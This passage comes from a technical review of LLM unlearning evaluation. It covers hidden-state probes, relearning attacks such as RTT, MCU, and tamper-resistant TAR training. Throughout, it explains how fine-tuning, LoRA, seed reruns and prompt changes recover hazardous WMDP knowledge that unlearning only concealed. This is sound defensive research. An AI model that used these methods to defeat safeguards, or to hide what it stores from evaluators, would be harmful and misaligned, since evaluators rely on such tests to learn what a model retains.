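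In TOFU, for example, the forget set has 400 questions about 20 authors, and an 80/20 split gives the probe 320 questions for training and 80 for testing. If the split is by question rather than by author, the probe trains on an average of 16 of each author's 20 questions and is tested on the other four. It may then predict the themes of an author's books from training answers about the author's city and genre. On MUSE, a training question and a test question may come from the same news article. On WMDP, training on other biology answers could help a probe produce an answer close enough to earn partial credit.

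A model that never learned the forget set would show how well the probe scores without that knowledge, but Reisizadeh and colleagues did not include one. If the same probe got 10% of the TOFU answers right from such a model and 30% from an unlearned one, the 20-point difference would measure what the unlearned model had kept. The published scores combine this baseline with any retained knowledge. A second check would keep all questions about an author on the same side of the probe's train-test split.

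Comparing methods avoids part of the problem, since every probe on a benchmark trains on the same answers. RMU's higher score relative to other methods on WMDP is therefore better evidence of retention than its score alone. The comparison is still inconclusive because RMU damages general ability less than most methods do, and a probe can learn new biology more easily from hidden states that still represent ordinary biology well.

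A null result from a generative probe would have the same limits as one from a linear probe. It would show only that this decoder, with this amount of training, could not generate the answers from the states these prompts produced. The positive results are more informative, and they fit the results of attacks on the same families of methods, but it remains uncertain how much of each score came from the model.

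### Training against the probes

In PARS, short for probe-adversarial representation suppression, Reisizadeh and colleagues use such decoders as the simulated attacker. With F for the forget loss and R for the retain loss, the objective is

min over θ of [ F(θ) + αR(θ) − (β/k) Σₗ D⁽ˡ⁾(θ, φ*) ]

D⁽ˡ⁾ is the error of a decoder that tries to predict forget-set text from the hidden states at layer l. The decoders φ* are the best the attacker can train against the current weights θ. The minus sign means that the model is trained to make those decoders fail. The sum runs over k chosen layers, and α and β weight the retain-set and attacker terms. Reisizadeh and colleagues used NPO as the forget loss.

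In the 16-layer Llama used for TOFU, the four attacked layers were 8, 10, 12 and 14, counting from zero. In the 32-layer Llama used for MUSE, they were 24, 26, 28 and 30, all in the last quarter of the network. Adding the decoders lengthened training by about two hours on each benchmark.

Relearning is outside this attack class because PARS's attacker trains decoders and never changes the model's weights. Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set, then measured recall again. The last column below is calculated from the others.

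| Test | Original | Method | Before relearning | After relearning | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, verbatim text | 56.3 | NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 74% |
| MUSE, verbatim text | 56.3 | SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 73% |
| MUSE, verbatim text | 56.3 | PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 47% |
| MUSE, questions | 63.7 | NPO | 41.3 | 50.1 | 39% |
| MUSE, questions | 63.7 | SAM | 42.3 | 50.1 | 36% |
| MUSE, questions | 63.7 | PARS | 40.1 | 45.3 | 22% |
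| TOFU | 26.7 | NPO | 18.6 | 20.4 | 22% |
| TOFU | 26.7 | PARS | 13.0 | 20.4 | 54% |

On MUSE, PARS ended with 35% less verbatim recall than SAM and about 10% less recall on questions. The paper's text gives larger reductions, 61% and 19%, which its table does not support. On TOFU, PARS started with a lower score than plain NPO but finished with the same score, so 75 steps of fine-tuning undid whatever additional forgetting the decoders had produced.

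The MUSE advantage is not good evidence of removal, because the fine-tuning attack taught the models some of the articles instead of only restoring old knowledge. After the attack, gradient difference scored 73.2 on verbatim text and SimNPO scored 78.9, both well above the original model's 56.3. PARS's lower score could therefore mean that its weights held less of the text, or that the model learned the supplied text more slowly. Testing on articles unrelated to those in the fine-tuning data would separate these explanations.

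### Other signs of what PARS leaves behind

PARS looks less effective under repeated sampling. Reisizadeh and colleagues drew random answers from each model and estimated how much of the forgotten content would appear in the best of 64. On TOFU, the original model scored 84.3, NPO 75.9 and PARS 73.7, so the decoders made almost no difference there. On the MUSE news articles, the original model scored 96.4, NPO 90.9, SAM 83.3 and PARS 80.6. This attack changes nothing inside the model and supplies no answers. The best of 64 attempts will include some lucky guesses, so the scores do not prove that PARS left most of the knowledge in place, but they give little support to the claim that it genuinely erases knowledge.

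A test for membership in the training data points to another kind of trace. For each token of a text, the test compares the model's probability for the actual token with its probabilities for the alternatives, then averages the results over the least likely 40% of tokens. A lower score means that the model gives the actual tokens lower probabilities relative to the alternatives. On the forget set, the original TOFU model scored −1.8, PARS scored −104.6, and the other unlearned models scored between −3.1 and −6.3.

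Reisizadeh and colleagues count this as the best result. But nothing in its training would lead a model that had never read about these authors to assign their biographies such low probabilities. The PARS model may have learned to avoid certain tokens, or to confidently produce something else whenever the subject comes up. Either way, if ordinary text scores normally, these scores create the privacy risk that Lee and colleagues describe. The target should be the score of a model never trained on the biographies, which may be far from the lowest possible score.

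### Was PARS tested with unfamiliar probes?

PARS was trained against generative decoders, so a held-out test of its hidden states would use a different kind of probe. Reisizadeh and colleagues probed PARS layer by layer on the MUSE questions, which extends the test beyond the four attacked layers, but they used only their own generative probe. They report that, in the final layers, the probes recovered more than the output revealed for all unlearning methods, which appears to include PARS.

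Their printed example is even narrower. After PARS, a decoder reading layer 28, one of the four layers PARS trained against, no longer finds the year 2005 in the hidden state for the question about Elton John's stag party. They did not try linear classifiers, nonlinear decoders or the logit lens on the PARS models. The probe evidence therefore cannot distinguish a model that lost the information from one that moved it to a form these decoders read poorly. In earlier work by Elazar and Goldberg, fair classifiers kept much of the hidden attribute even after the training adversary's accuracy fell almost to chance.

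Rupa and Andy ran the kind of test that PARS lacks. Their own method, probe-geometry alignment, also trains against a probe. At each chosen layer, it finds the direction that separates memorized passages from paraphrases, then brings the two groups together along it. It finds the direction again at regular intervals because training shifts it. On Pythia-70M, this made the model much less likely to output the memorized passages while keeping 89% of its general ability by their measure.

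They then gave an attacker eight types of classifier, including nonlinear ones, and let the attacker average hidden states over all the tokens in a passage, whereas the method had trained only on the last token. With averaging, a new linear probe still scored up to 0.955, and the best classifier reached 0.979. These scores are less certain than they look because the set of passages was small. With randomly shuffled labels, the best linear score across five layers reached 0.929 about one time in twenty. The averaged linear probe's 0.955 is still slightly higher than that, so the training probably missed information outside the last token.

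When Rupa and Andy extended the training to averaged states, the score of a new linear probe fell to 0.548 in one middle layer. The best nonlinear classifier still scored 0.789 there, and the linear score returned to 0.929 in the last layer. In a similar experiment on Mistral-7B, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to between 0.50 and 0.71 at the five trained layers, but was still 0.88 at the best layer outside that group.

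A probe can have an accuracy of zero even when the hidden states still contain the information. In one test of Pythia-70M's last layer, a new probe put every unseen passage in the wrong category, and reversing its answers made it perfect. The same thing happened in the constructed example where r₂ had changed sign. Rupa and Andy therefore report either the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is higher. They compare it with the same statistic for shuffled labels, since taking the higher value pushes even random guesses above 0.5.

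Their experiments concern memorized boilerplate rather than separate facts, and a 70-million-parameter model may differ from larger ones. They still give a specific reason to doubt PARS's hidden-state results, because the leaks appeared in the token positions, classifier types and layers that training had left out. Testing PARS in the same way would require only new probes on the existing models and on a never-trained one. If those probes also failed, the remaining possibility would be that the facts are stored but the prompt never brings them into the hidden states, as RMU illustrates.

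## Relearning from independent facts

When fine-tuning brings back a forgotten answer, the answer may have been in the weights all along, or the fine-tuning may have taught it. An attacker who fine-tunes on forget-set text cannot easily tell which. Sheshadri and colleagues kept the risk of teaching low by using only two texts, but this also made the attack weaker, so its failure is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. With more text, some of the MUSE models reproduced articles better than the original model had.

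In 2024 Deeb and Roger proposed a test that avoids this dilemma. The attacker fine-tunes the model on some of the forgotten facts, and the model is then tested only on others that can't be inferred from them.

### Retraining on T, testing on V

Two facts are independent if knowing one does not help in guessing the other, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975) and the year Pac-Man came out (1980). The developer unlearns a large set of such facts, and the evaluator then splits them at random into two groups, T and V. In retraining on T (RTT), the evaluator fine-tunes the unlearned model on the correct answers for T and measures its accuracy on V.

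T contains no information about V, so any accuracy on V above chance must come from the weights. Fine-tuning on T can still help the attacker recover V, because the unlearning treated both groups of facts alike. If unlearning trained the model to withhold the dates of historical events, fine-tuning it to give the dates in T again may also make it give the dates in V.

Deeb and Roger state the developer's goal as finding the unlearning procedure U that minimises

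max over attacks of E[accuracy on V of Attack(U(θ), T)]

Here U has unlearned both T and V, and E averages over random splits. RTT is one possible attack, so it gives a lower bound on what the best attacker could recover.

The experiments used four sets of facts, each with five splits of 157 four-option questions. In each set, four splits (628 questions) served as T and the fifth as V.

| Set | Where the model learned the facts | How the researchers limited overlap |
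|---|---|---|
| Years: dates of 20th-century events | Pretraining | Random splits of separate events |
| MMLU | Pretraining | Each split covers a different group of subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | Pretraining | Removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill |
| Random Birthdays | Fine-tuning | Generated the names and birth years at random |

Filtering reduced WMDP from 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785. Many of the original questions relied on the same piece of information, so training a model on one would have taught it the answer to another.

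Running RTT on a model never trained on T or V tests whether the two are independent. Deeb and Roger did this for the random birthdays and reached at most 31.2% accuracy on V. Guessing on 157 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the best of several runs could score that high by luck. They report no such control for the other three sets, whose facts Llama 3 had already learned in pretraining. For those sets, the case for independence depends on how they chose and filtered the questions.

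### Pretrained facts came back

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on texts that state wrong answers. They unlearned from plain text but ran RTT and the test with multiple-choice questions, since losing a fact should not depend on its format. They limited the unlearning so that each model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain set.

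On all three sets of pretrained facts, RTT restored at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Harsher unlearning made little difference. Even when RMU was applied to the dates so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, RTT brought back most of the dates. The need to protect other knowledge therefore does not explain why the methods failed to remove these facts.

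On the random birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rate for the other two methods was under 35%. Something similar happened on TOFU, whose facts also enter the model through fine-tuning. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) retrained unlearned models on a tenth of the forget set and measured how much their answers on the rest overlapped with the correct wording. RMU's score rose from 14 to 88, close to the original model's 90, while gradient difference's score rose from 19 to only 45. Questions about the same invented author can appear in both the retraining and test questions, so this is a looser test than RTT, but RMU again recovered more than gradient difference.

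A low score on fine-tuned facts may correctly measure removal and still overstate how well the method works in general. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which gradient difference can reverse. Pretraining repeats a fact in many contexts and may embed it more deeply. A developer who tests only on invented authors or birthdays could then conclude that a method removes knowledge, when it removes only knowledge recently added by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, so it is unclear how general the difference is.

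That result was also sensitive to duplicate names in the data. In an earlier version of the birthday set, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and RTT recovered the information after every method. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and wrong-answer training.

### What a recovery rate counts

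Deeb and Roger summarise each experiment with a ratio:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT) / (accuracy on V of the original model after RTT)

The original model also goes through RTT because practice with the question format can raise its score. If, for example, the unlearned model reached 0.62 and the original 0.70, the recovery rate would be 0.62 / 0.70, or 89%. But guessing alone would score 0.25. Subtracting that from both scores gives 0.37 / 0.45, or 82%, which is a better estimate of how much of the knowledge came back.

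The correction matters most when recovery is low. In the same case, a model that had lost every fact would score 0.25, a recovery rate of 36%. On the random birthdays, if the original model scored near 98%, the never-trained model's score of 31.2% would be a recovery rate of 32%. A rate under 35% is therefore close to what complete removal would produce.

The recovery rate also ignores the score just after unlearning, so a method that barely lowers accuracy will get a high rate even though it has hidden nothing. Gap closed uses that score. If the model in the made-up case had fallen to 0.30 before RTT, the gap closed would be 0.32 / 0.40, or 80%. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025), which tests a later method with RTT on the random birthdays, reports the plain difference, which would be 32 points in the made-up case, and also calls it recovery. Figures from different papers can be compared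 only after they are converted to the same measure.

### A model built to hide

To test whether RTT detects hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger made a model that they knew contained it. They froze the second half of the model's layers and fine-tuned the first half on the random birthdays until the model answered 98% correctly, so the new facts had to be in the first half. They then froze the first half and ran gradient difference on the second half alone, which left the birthdays in the weights.

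They also made the hiding selective by using other random people's birthdays as the retain set, so the model had to withhold some people's birth years while still giving others'.

Accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set and was 82% on the retained birthdays. RTT then raised accuracy on the held-out forgotten birthdays to 83%, about the same as on the retained ones. Hiding the facts took many attempts, but RTT recovered them without repeated trials.

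This experiment also makes removal a more plausible explanation for the low recovery on ordinary fine-tuned facts. It shows that RTT can recover random birthdays when gradient difference has only hidden them, yet RTT recovered few when gradient difference could change every layer. This is not proof, because unlearning that can change every layer may also hide facts in ways that unlearning limited to half the network cannot.

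### Facts hidden separately

Deeb and Roger concede that RTT could miss facts if unlearning hides each one separately. If each fact were blocked in a different part of the network, retraining on T would unblock the facts in T but not those in V. The V facts would seem to be gone although the weights still held them.

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) split the forget set into groups and unlearned them in stages. With three groups, A, B and C, they first unlearned A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearned A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearned all three. They hypothesise that each stage adds its own mechanism of suppression. If so, retraining on C should undo only the last mechanism, which covers all three groups, and the first two should still suppress A.

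The table shows accuracy on the tested WMDP questions after retraining Zephyr-7B on other groups, using either questions or related plain text. The first and last rows come from models with three groups, and the middle row comes from models with four.

| Retrained on | Tested on | RMU, questions | RMU, plain text | Layered RMU, questions | Layered RMU, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43% | 50% | 26% | 36% |
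| B, C and D | A | 47% | 55% | 31% | 51% |
| A | C | 45% | 49% | 50% | 54% |

Layered RMU scored 26% on A, practically chance, after retraining on questions from C, but 36% after retraining on plain text. The first result alone might have suggested that the facts in A were gone. In the four-group model, retraining on plain text from the other three groups raised accuracy on A to 51%, almost as high as with ordinary RMU. Some of the text may have taught the model answers to A, and Qian and colleagues did not run the same attack on a never-trained model.

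The scores before retraining are another sign that the A facts were still in the model. In the three-group model, layered RMU got 15% on A, which is more than three standard errors below chance on 245 questions. The model had probably learned to avoid the correct answers, though it may instead have favored one answer letter that was rarely right.

Training a model against RTT could also favor separate blocks. Suppose the simulated attacker retrains the model on a random part of the forget set (T), and the developer trains it to keep failing on the rest (V). One shared block would do badly, because undoing it for T would also restore access to V. Separate blocks would do as well as removing the knowledge. This is an inference, because Qian and colleagues produced separate blocks by unlearning in stages, without a simulated attacker. Their work shows that a model can still store knowledge when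 RTT recovers little of it, but not that adversarial training produces such a model.

Their results also suggest a remedy: retraining with several kinds of material. Plain text was usually the stronger attack on RMU and its layered version, but it had no consistent advantage against SimNPO. An evaluator who used only one format could easily pick the weaker one for the model being tested.

### Text that contains no answers

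RTT requires a list of independent facts, which a real attacker may not have. In 2024 two groups studied attackers who have only ordinary text.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, retrained unlearned models on text that covered the same subject but left out the answers. One test used TOFU's invented authors. The original model could name two books by one author, *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. After unlearning, it gave a made-up second title. After retraining on questions that mentioned only the first book, it named *Le Petit Sultan* again. A model could hardly guess that title, so it must have come from the weights. Across such tests, retraining recovered the missing title more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after more extensive unlearning.

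They also retrained models on general background about topics in WMDP, drawn from public articles, after making sure that this text answered none of the test questions. A language model graded the models' written answers from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent, which only raises error on the forget set. Retraining raised the average to 6.2.

Some of that rise may not be recovered hazardous knowledge. The grader looked for relevant answers, and gradient ascent had left the model writing badly on these topics. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measured this kind of damage by fine-tuning a Zephyr model unlearned by gradient ascent. Accuracy on the forget set rose by 17 points, but accuracy on general questions rose by 28, from 26% to 55%. The paper concludes that the fine-tuning had partly repaired a broken model. Still, if the fine-tuning text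 did not contain the forgotten facts, a model that answers correctly again must have stored them, even if general damage had kept it from producing them.

Hu and colleagues then examined why retraining on one piece of text restores another. They made a model memorise lists of names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They retrained it on the lists cut off at "Anthony", so that it never saw "Mark" after that name. When the pair had occurred seven times in the original data, the model completed it in every test after the longest retraining. With three occurrences it did so 23% of the time, and with one occurrence never. Retraining on less related text restored the pair less often, in 20% of tests with women's names and 9% with gibberish.

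Relearning may depend more on the form of the training text than on its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that similar sentence structure drives recovery, and reports that text about the same people in a different format did not restore the forgotten information. If so, RTT should be a strong attack, because its T and V questions have the same form. The shared form cannot supply a missing birth year, so a successful recovery is still good evidence that the model retained the fact. But an attack that uses text on the right subject may fail only because its sentences are structured differently.

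Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, went further by fine-tuning on general web text that was not chosen for any connection to the forget set. The models had been unlearned with RMU or LLMU, a method that raises error on the forget set while holding the model's other outputs steady.

| Model and method | WMDP biology, original | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on general web text |
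|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |

The scores after unlearning were very low partly because the models often gave no answer. When the Llama model unlearned with LLMU did answer, it was right 59% of the time. General web text contains some biology, but it is very unlikely that four models each learned just enough from it to return to their original scores. Doshi and Stickland conclude that the methods had trained a filter that stops the model from answering. That seems right for these models, which had no adversarial hardening.

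Yang and colleagues looked for such a filter inside models. They estimated how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of a forgotten answer by multiplying the neuron's activation by the slope of that probability with respect to the activation. Unlearning mostly strengthened the neurons that lowered the probability, and only slightly weakened those that raised it. If the same neurons suppress many facts, fine-tuning that disturbs them would restore all of those facts together, which would explain why RTT works. The estimates rely on local slopes and are only indirect evidence of where a fact is stored.

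Their own tests with unrelated text are less convincing than Doshi and Stickland's. After general instruction training, unlearned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama answered 13% to 33% of the forgotten questions correctly, up from zero. Each question had three options, and the researchers had kept only the questions that each model got wrong after unlearning, so random guessing would be enough to raise the score from zero to about a third.

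### Changing the directions that relearning leaves alone

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026) reports much lower recovery under RTT. The paper uses principal component analysis to rank the directions in a model's internal activations by how much the activations vary along them across forget-set text. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but it reversed changes to the minor components much less.

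A simplified theory gives the share of the change that relearning reverses along component k after t steps as

1 − exp(−c·σₖ²·t)

where σₖ² is the variation along that component and c is a constant. If relearning has reversed 95% of the change along a dominant component, it will have reversed only about 3% along a component with a hundredth of the variation.

The proposed method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the average direction and the top components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so training must act mostly on the minor components. MCU worked best when combined with two earlier techniques, MLP Breaking and CIR. MLP Breaking turns the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction, and CIR removes dominant components from the weight updates.

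The comparison also included sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the weight-perturbation form of adversarial hardening. The first row of the table gives scores on V for Llama-3.1-8B before unlearning, and the other rows give scores after RTT.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| NPO | 57.1 | 66.7 | 63.4 |
| NPO with SAM | 57.7 | 61.9 | 62.9 |
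| RMU | 54.6 | 49.8 | 64.3 |
| RMU with MCU | 53.9 | 48.7 | 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 28.5 | 31.4 | 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

Hardening NPO with SAM left nearly all the knowledge recoverable. After RTT, the hardened models had 87% to 100% of the original score, counting only the points above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers had filtered the questions to keep T and V separate, so retraining could have taught the models little of this knowledge. In these models, SAM had concealed the knowledge, and RTT made it accessible again. SAM was more effective when the researchers added it to MLP Breaking with CIR, and on cybersecurity that combination scored lower than MCU.

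By the same measure, the best MCU combination kept 20% of the original score on cybersecurity, 4% on biology and 14% on the dates. Among versions that had forgotten equally well before the attack, RTT brought the cybersecurity score to 38.9 without MCU and 32.6 with it, so lower starting scores do not fully explain MCU's advantage over MLP Breaking with CIR. Subtracting the same number of random components instead of the top ones gave 37.6, so the choice of components matters. MCU also lowered recovery on Gemma and Qwen models.

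These results are the strongest evidence for removal under RTT so far, but they have two weaknesses. The researchers chose how many components to subtract partly based on which choices gave low accuracy after RTT, so RTT was not a held-out attack. This probably had little effect, since most of the alternatives they list gave similar scores. The test groups were also small, with about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions.

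The scoring can also hide knowledge, because it averages the probability the model gives the right option instead of counting correct answers. A model that gave the right option 31% and each of the other three 23% on every question would score 31, close to chance, but an attacker who took its top choice would get every answer right. Reporting accuracy as well would show whether this happened.

MCU's researchers argue that minor components encode details specific to each text, so retraining on related examples cannot reconstruct them. This raises a more basic problem, because the theory would explain the low recovery equally well whether MCU had erased the details that make up each fact or blocked each fact in its own direction. Deeb and Roger say RTT may miss facts that are hidden separately in this way.

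The researchers also designed an attack against MCU's mechanism. The attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its internal activations on T. This raised a model unlearned by gradient ascent to 58.6 on cybersecurity, fully restoring the original score, but the MCU model reached only 28.7 on cybersecurity and 28.0 on biology. Plain RTT recovered more on cybersecurity, so this attack was not clearly stronger, even though it required more access. Like RTT, it trains on T and can miss knowledge tested by V if the effect of training does not spread. Hostile prompts or probes applied directly to the V questions would not depend on that spread, but the researchers say they have not yet tested prompt attacks.

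## Training against fine-tuning: slow recovery and absent knowledge

Hardening NPO against small weight changes left nearly all the knowledge recoverable by fine-tuning. TAR simulates whole fine-tuning runs instead. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced it for models whose weights anyone can download. The goal was a model that would still fail hazardous questions after an attacker had fine-tuned it for hundreds of steps. Complete success would also make it harder for evaluators to find out what an unlearned model still stores, because fine-tuning is their best tool for doing so.

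### How TAR works

TAR's first phase is ordinary unlearning. Much like RMU, it pushes hidden states on forget-set text toward random vectors, with a fixed vector for each token. Fine-tuning easily undoes this phase. In the biology experiment, the phase lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's WMDP score from 70.5% to 27.3%, but the average fine-tuning attack raised it to 61.6%.

The second phase adds the simulated attacker. Each of its 750 rounds has four steps:

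1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points in that run, test the copy on forget-set text that the simulated attack did not use.
3. Work out which change to the weights would make the copy do worse on that text, and make this change to the original model.
4. In the same update, keep the original's predictions and hidden states on retain-set text close to what they were.

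The objective is

min over θ of λ₁ · E[ L(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · R(θ)

attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, L is low when the attacked copy does badly on forget-set text, R is the retain-set loss, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between L and R. E averages over the attacks the developer chose to simulate, whereas LAT searches for the worst change within a limit.

Step 3 uses an approximation because tracing exactly how each starting weight affects all 64 steps of the attack would take too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR treats the attack's total change to the weights as fixed. Under this assumption, moving the original model moves the attacked copy by the same amount, so the developer can calculate the harmful direction on the copy and apply it directly to the original.

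The choice of L matters greatly. When training raised the attacker's own prediction error, the model learned to make that error very large for the first few steps, but the simulated attacker then recovered quickly. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore rewarded high entropy, which is greatest when the copy gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. With this loss, the simulated attack eventually failed at every step.

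In one test on a TAR model, the attacker's error never fell below 7 in 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 1,100. A model that lacked hazardous knowledge would not behave like this. Even if it had never read any virology, it would still know English, so it would predict most words in a virology paper far better than chance, and fine-tuning on such papers would teach it more. TAR had made the model very bad at learning this kind of text, which is different from removing what it already knew.

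### What TAR achieved in 2024

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on their biology model and 24 on their chemistry and cybersecurity models. Scores below are percentages, and the scores after attack are averages over these attacks. The gap closed is calculated from the other columns and the original model's score.

| Subject | Model | Unrelated subjects, before attack | WMDP, before attack | WMDP, after attack | Gap closed |
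|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Original | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 | – |
| Biology | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 86% |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 17% |
| Chemistry | Original | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 | – |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 91% |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 | −7% |
| Cybersecurity | Original | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 | – |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 75% |
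| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 22% |

No earlier method came close to this resistance, but TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points. It did not block all learning, since fine-tuning the biology model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its WMDP score by only 2 points. However, Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when an attack on hazardous knowledge failed, the attacked model also did badly on the subjects it was supposed to retain.

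A control experiment in the TAR paper shows why a low score after an attack is poor evidence of removal. A version trained without TAR's first phase still scored 47.3% on WMDP biology before any attack, so it retained much of the knowledge. After the fine-tuning attacks it averaged 35.5%, almost the same as full TAR's 35.2%. Fine-tuning had made this model worse at questions it could already answer. An evaluator who saw only the 35.5% might have concluded that there was little knowledge to recover.

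### The developer chooses the attacks

The developer chooses which attacks make up TAR's attack class. For each hazardous subject, Tamirisa and colleagues simulated six attacks, all of which updated every weight in the model. Many people instead use low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. TAR resisted this kind of fine-tuning unevenly.

Fabien Roger, who developed the RTT test with Deeb, raised the same weakness in an online discussion of that work. A reader replied that the problem could be devastating, since almost everyone who fine-tunes open models uses low-rank fine-tuning. Roger thought it less serious, because a developer could add low-rank fine-tuning to the simulated attacks, but did not find it reassuring that resistance to full fine-tuning had failed to carry over.

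Tamirisa and colleagues had already patched TAR in this way against a two-stage fine-tuning attack that broke earlier versions. When they added it to the list of training attacks, the average score after that attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. A developer can therefore extend TAR's resistance, but an attack added to training is no longer a held-out test. Other attacks were also added to the test suite because they had broken an intermediate version of TAR, so the final averages come partly from attacks that influenced the method.

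A software bug made the tests in the first release even less independent. A default setting overrode the random seeds, so the test attacks presented their data in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. After fixing the bug, Tamirisa and colleagues found that resistance was consistent for 500 steps, but by 1,000 steps it varied with the order of the data.

Simulating more and stronger attacks is an obvious way to improve the method. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) does this for refusal with a method called PATCHER, which kept its advantage over other defences as the attacks grew longer. The paper still suggests simulating more types of attacker, with different optimizers and learning rates.

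### Later tests of TAR

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the version of TAR that unlearns hazardous biology. It also tested RepNoise, but only the TAR results concern unlearning, because the RepNoise tests measured whether the model answered harmful requests.

They first reran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, with different random seeds. The published scores fell within the range of their results, but the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the score before unlearning. An attacker could therefore defeat the defence by rerunning an attack with different seeds. Using another implementation of the same kind of fine-tuning or changing the training schedule made recovery more consistent. Low-rank fine-tuning largely restored the knowledge, as it had in the original study.

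The average that Tamirisa and colleagues reported hid much of this weakness. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 biology attacks in the first version of the Tamirisa paper were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Many similar failed attacks can lower the average even though an attacker needs only one that works.

The first public TAR model also had a weakness that could be exposed without fine-tuning. It scored near chance in WMDP's standard format, but above 45% when the prompt format was changed and GPT-4o or a person read its written answers. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to forget-set material in the data meant to preserve general ability. A corrected model lacked this weakness, but Qi and colleagues found it overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

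In their most informative test of removal, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the corrected model only on the retain set, which covers knowledge it was supposed to keep. The WMDP score still largely recovered. They argue that text without the forgotten information cannot restore it, so it must have remained in the model. The retain text came from a biology-related collection and may have supplied a few answers, and they did not give the same text to a never-trained reference. Still, it seems unlikely to have taught the model most of what WMDP covers. TAR's result in the eleven-attack comparison, where only 19% of the gap closed, therefore looks more like concealment than removal.

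### How long resistance lasts for refusal

Two larger studies from 2026 tested how durable resistance to fine-tuning is, but they studied refusal, not unlearning. A model that refuses to answer still has the knowledge, and the attacks train it on harmful answers, so the results cannot show whether unlearning removed anything.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defences, including TAR, and finds that each protects against a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated training run. An attacker can always exceed that limit by training for longer once the model is released. The paper tests this on six of the defences, though not on TAR, by continuing the same attack on four models.

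Harmfulness, which a judge model scored from 0 to 1, was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average and by as little as 0.022. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, under the most aggressive setting, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for a model with no defence. One of the six was defended with Fan and colleagues' sharpness-aware unlearning method, which Zloczower and colleagues had adapted from hazardous biology to harmful requests.

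One defence, VAA, kept Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout. That model had lost general ability before the attack, scoring 0.425 against 0.664 for the undefended model. Every run used a single seed and the same attack data, and the longest attack was limited, so nobody knows whether VAA would have withstood a longer one.

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) applied nine types of attack to 21 models and searched for the most effective settings in each case. They counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10% of its general ability. The worst harmfulness score exceeded 0.74 for every model, including one that its developers had hardened with LAT.

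A released TAR model did slightly better than most, with a worst score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general exam, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues trained TAR models themselves, average harmfulness under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one base model and did not improve on two others.

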